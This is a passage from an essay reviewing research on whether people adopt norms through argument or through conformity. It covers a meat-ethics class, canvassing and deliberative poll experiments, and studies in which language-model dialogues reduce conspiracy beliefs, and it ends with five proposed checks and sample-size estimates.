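Reading and discussion alone seem to have changed what some students bought, although that result was only just significant (*p* = .047). The film may have added to the effect on purchases, but it made no difference to students' opinions. The instructor's diet had little effect on purchases. The share of purchases with meat fell from 30 to 23 percent among students with vegetarian instructors and from 28 to 23 percent among students with other instructors.

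Classmates seem to have had more influence on a pledge students made in class. At the end of each class, the instructor left the room and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39 percent did, but the rate ranged from 1 of 19 students in one class to 11 of 14 in another. If students had decided independently and every class had been equally willing, the standard deviation of the rates would have been about 11 or 12 percentage points, but it was 19. One instructor reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

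Students' stated opinions also predicted their behaviour poorly. After the classes, meat made up 20 percent of purchases by students who agreed that eating it is unethical and 26 percent of purchases by those who did not.

These results don't show that the quality of the argument mattered, because nobody gave some students a good argument and others a bad one. Students may have trusted a philosophy course to assign arguments worth believing. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues tracked purchases for weeks or a few months, and the pandemic ended their plan to follow students longer. They describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues in which economics students heard about the climate and health effects of meat. The students' meat purchases fell from 58 to 54 percent, then drifted back by the end of the year. In 2023, however, Jalil and colleagues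 reported a reduction that lasted three years.

### Conversations on the doorstep

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested whether door-to-door canvassing could change voters' minds. In Miami in 2015, 56 canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They asked voters to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. Canvassers talked with other voters about recycling instead. The 501 people who came to the door then received online surveys that did not mention the visit.

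People who had talked with canvassers about transgender people rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100, and were still more accepting three months later. Canvassers who were not transgender were also effective, so voters were not just being polite to a transgender canvasser.

A larger experiment in 2018, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, tested which part of the conversation matters. In the full version, canvassers and voters exchanged stories about immigrants they knew and about times when someone had shown them compassion. The short version kept the arguments and the corrections of common misconceptions but left out the stories. Canvassers reached 2,374 people. The full version increased support for policies favourable to immigrants by 0.11 standard deviations after a week and 0.08 after three to six months, while the short version had no detectable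 effect. The short conversations also averaged only 5 minutes, compared with 11 for the full ones, so length may explain part of the difference.

Canvassers in these experiments also listened without judging, which many people think is what makes such conversations work. *Listen for a change?* reports an experiment that tested listening and storytelling separately. Trained canvassers talked by video with 1,485 people about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened carefully and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy opinions for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*,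 tested several kinds of storytelling separately, and their results support "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

It is hard to say whether a story counts as a reason. It can teach listeners something they did not know, such as how a person came to live in a country illegally. But a campaigner's chosen story is weak evidence about millions of people, and an opposing campaigner could choose one about a crime victim. These canvassers all argued for liberal positions, so the experiments don't show whether the method works equally well for conservative ones.

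### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public meets for a few days to discuss political issues. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts from different sides. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after.

In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a poll called America in One Room and compared them with a control group that stayed at home. Participants moved away from some of their own party's positions. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80 to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about 60 to 20 percent. A year later, participants voted differently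 from the control group, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater interest in politics.

If people in these meetings were mostly yielding to others at the table, members of each small group should end up with more similar opinions. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues looked for this in 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They found only a faint tendency for members to become more alike, and no general tendency for groups to become more extreme or to adopt the views of their more privileged members. This is good evidence against strong pressure within the small groups, but it can't rule out pressure across the whole event, such as a shared sense that reasonable people end up near the middle. Participants also got the briefings, the experts and the discussion together, so nobody can tell which of these changed their minds.

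### Counter-evidence without a group

Arguments can also change beliefs when no group is present. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against their reasons over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

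In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. The researchers had found that they applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* adds that a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and the reduction was still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

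People might have yielded to the machine because they thought it was neutral or knew more than they did. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this with 2,193 people by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect held up when they:

- told people that the model would try to change their minds
- presented the conversation as a debate
- instructed the model to inform people instead of persuading them
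- halved the length of its replies
- replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person.

The effect became much smaller only when researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or arguments. According to *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, such conversations also work on people who think they are talking to a human. Together, these results are the clearest evidence in this field that reasons can change minds without a group. But people could rarely check the model's facts during the conversation, so they still had to trust it.

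Conversations with a language model reduce belief in conspiracy theories less when there is less evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested such conversations within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, investigators knew so little about the gunman that the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution.

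A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, while a norm is about what people should do. Changing someone's mind about a norm may be harder if the norm ties them to a family, church or party. The cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar calls beliefs that create such ties "functional", and told Nautilus that we should not expect information alone to have a large effect on them. One experiment suggests that information can still have some effect. Researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and had them either talk with a language model or take part in a control condition. The conversations substantially reduced belief in the theory, and people who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

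### Five checks on how someone came to a norm

These designs suggest five questions to ask about someone who holds a norm. The table applies them to a norm the American left tends to promote, that people should not eat factory-farmed meat, and one the right tends to promote, that everyone should stand for the national anthem. Each cell describes what we would expect of someone who holds the norm because of the reasons for it.

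| Check | Factory-farmed meat | Standing for the anthem |
|---|---|---|
| Does the view hold in private? | Avoids the meat when eating alone | Says in an anonymous survey that kneeling is wrong |
| Does it survive a change of company? | Still avoids it after moving in with meat eaters | Still thinks kneeling is wrong after joining a team that kneels |
| Does it respond to argument quality? | Becomes less sure after good evidence that the animals suffer little, but not after a joke about vegans | Becomes less sure after a good case that kneeling is respectful, but not after an insult to fans |
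| Does it ignore headcounts that carry no information? | Is unmoved by a level of support that a computer picked at random | Is unmoved by a level of support that a computer picked at random |
| Does it extend to similar cases? | Also objects to eggs from hens in crowded cages | Also objects when protesters on the right turn their backs on the anthem |

A view that disappears in private was probably compliance. But a view that persists in private may still rest on a mistaken idea of what peers think, as may have happened with the Princeton men. Checking private behavior also works better for some norms than others. Receipts can show whether someone avoids meat when nobody is watching, but standing for the anthem is a public gesture, so staying seated when it plays on television at home is not hypocritical.

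People choose their company, so they can hold a view for decades without finding out whether it would survive a change of company. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that women who became more liberal at Bennington College in the 1930s were mostly still liberal about 25 years later, partly because they had married and befriended people who agreed with them. A view that does survive such a change may still be an unexamined conviction from childhood, and someone who changes their mind among new friends may have heard a better argument there.

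*Just the Facts* comes closest to testing whether people respond to argument quality, since the researchers removed the evidence and arguments and the effect shrank. This test is harder to use on norms because researchers have to decide which arguments are good, and their own politics may affect the choice. People who have already heard the best arguments on both sides may not change their views, and a skilled partisan may find a real flaw in a good argument because they dislike its conclusion.

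Other people's agreement can be good evidence, so a fair test of whether people adopt a norm to fit in must tell them how many others agree using a number that gives no evidence about the norm. Even then, people's answers may move towards any number they have just seen, without any wish to fit in. Some headcounts also matter for the norm itself, since whether kneeling is disrespectful depends partly on how many people see it that way, and a boycott of factory farms does more for animals if many people join.

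**Similar cases.** People who adopt every position of their party will look consistent on any case where the party has a position, so researchers need cases where it has none. A careful person may also have a good reason to treat two cases differently, such as thinking that hens suffer and oysters don't. The evidence on how far a change in one belief spreads to others is mixed. The 2024 conversations with GPT-4 Turbo also reduced belief in unrelated conspiracy theories. A month after the conversations about the Kirk shooting, participants were no less likely to believe conspiracy theories about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan, although their general belief in conspiracies was slightly lower.

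None of these researchers applied all five checks to the same people. For meat, students' anonymous answers and receipts provide some evidence on the first check, and the uneven pledge rates suggest some promises would fail the second. None of the studies covers the anthem. A person could pass every check and still be wrong, because the checks concern how someone holds a view, not whether it is true.

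### Whether thinking style predicts the route

None of these studies shows that reflective or open-minded people are more likely than others to adopt a norm through reasons rather than by yielding. Most did not measure thinking style. In the 2018 canvassing experiment, the effects did not differ clearly with education, race or party, but none of these measures thinking style.

*Just the Facts* analyzes whether actively open-minded people responded more to the 2024 conversations. Participants answered the open-mindedness questions about 12 days after the conversation, which might have affected their answers. Such an analysis can also show only whether open-minded people respond more to evidence. To learn whether arguments or other people's agreement sways them, researchers would have to measure thinking style first, then randomly give some people arguments and others only a report of how many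 people agree.

Testing whether an argument moves reflective people more than others would be difficult in door-to-door studies. Suppose an argument moves reflective people by 0.2 standard deviations and others by 0.1. If half the participants heard the argument, researchers would need about 12,500 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or about 4,500 if they adjusted for earlier opinions that correlated at .8 with later ones. For the 2018 experiment, researchers wrote to 217,600 voters and reached 2,374 at the door.

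Conversations with a language model would be more practical, because their effects on belief in conspiracy theories in 2024 were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. If reflective people moved by 1.0 standard deviations and others by 0.6, about 800 participants would be enough to detect the difference, even without adjusting for earlier opinions. Effects on a contested norm would probably be smaller, and the study would then need more people.
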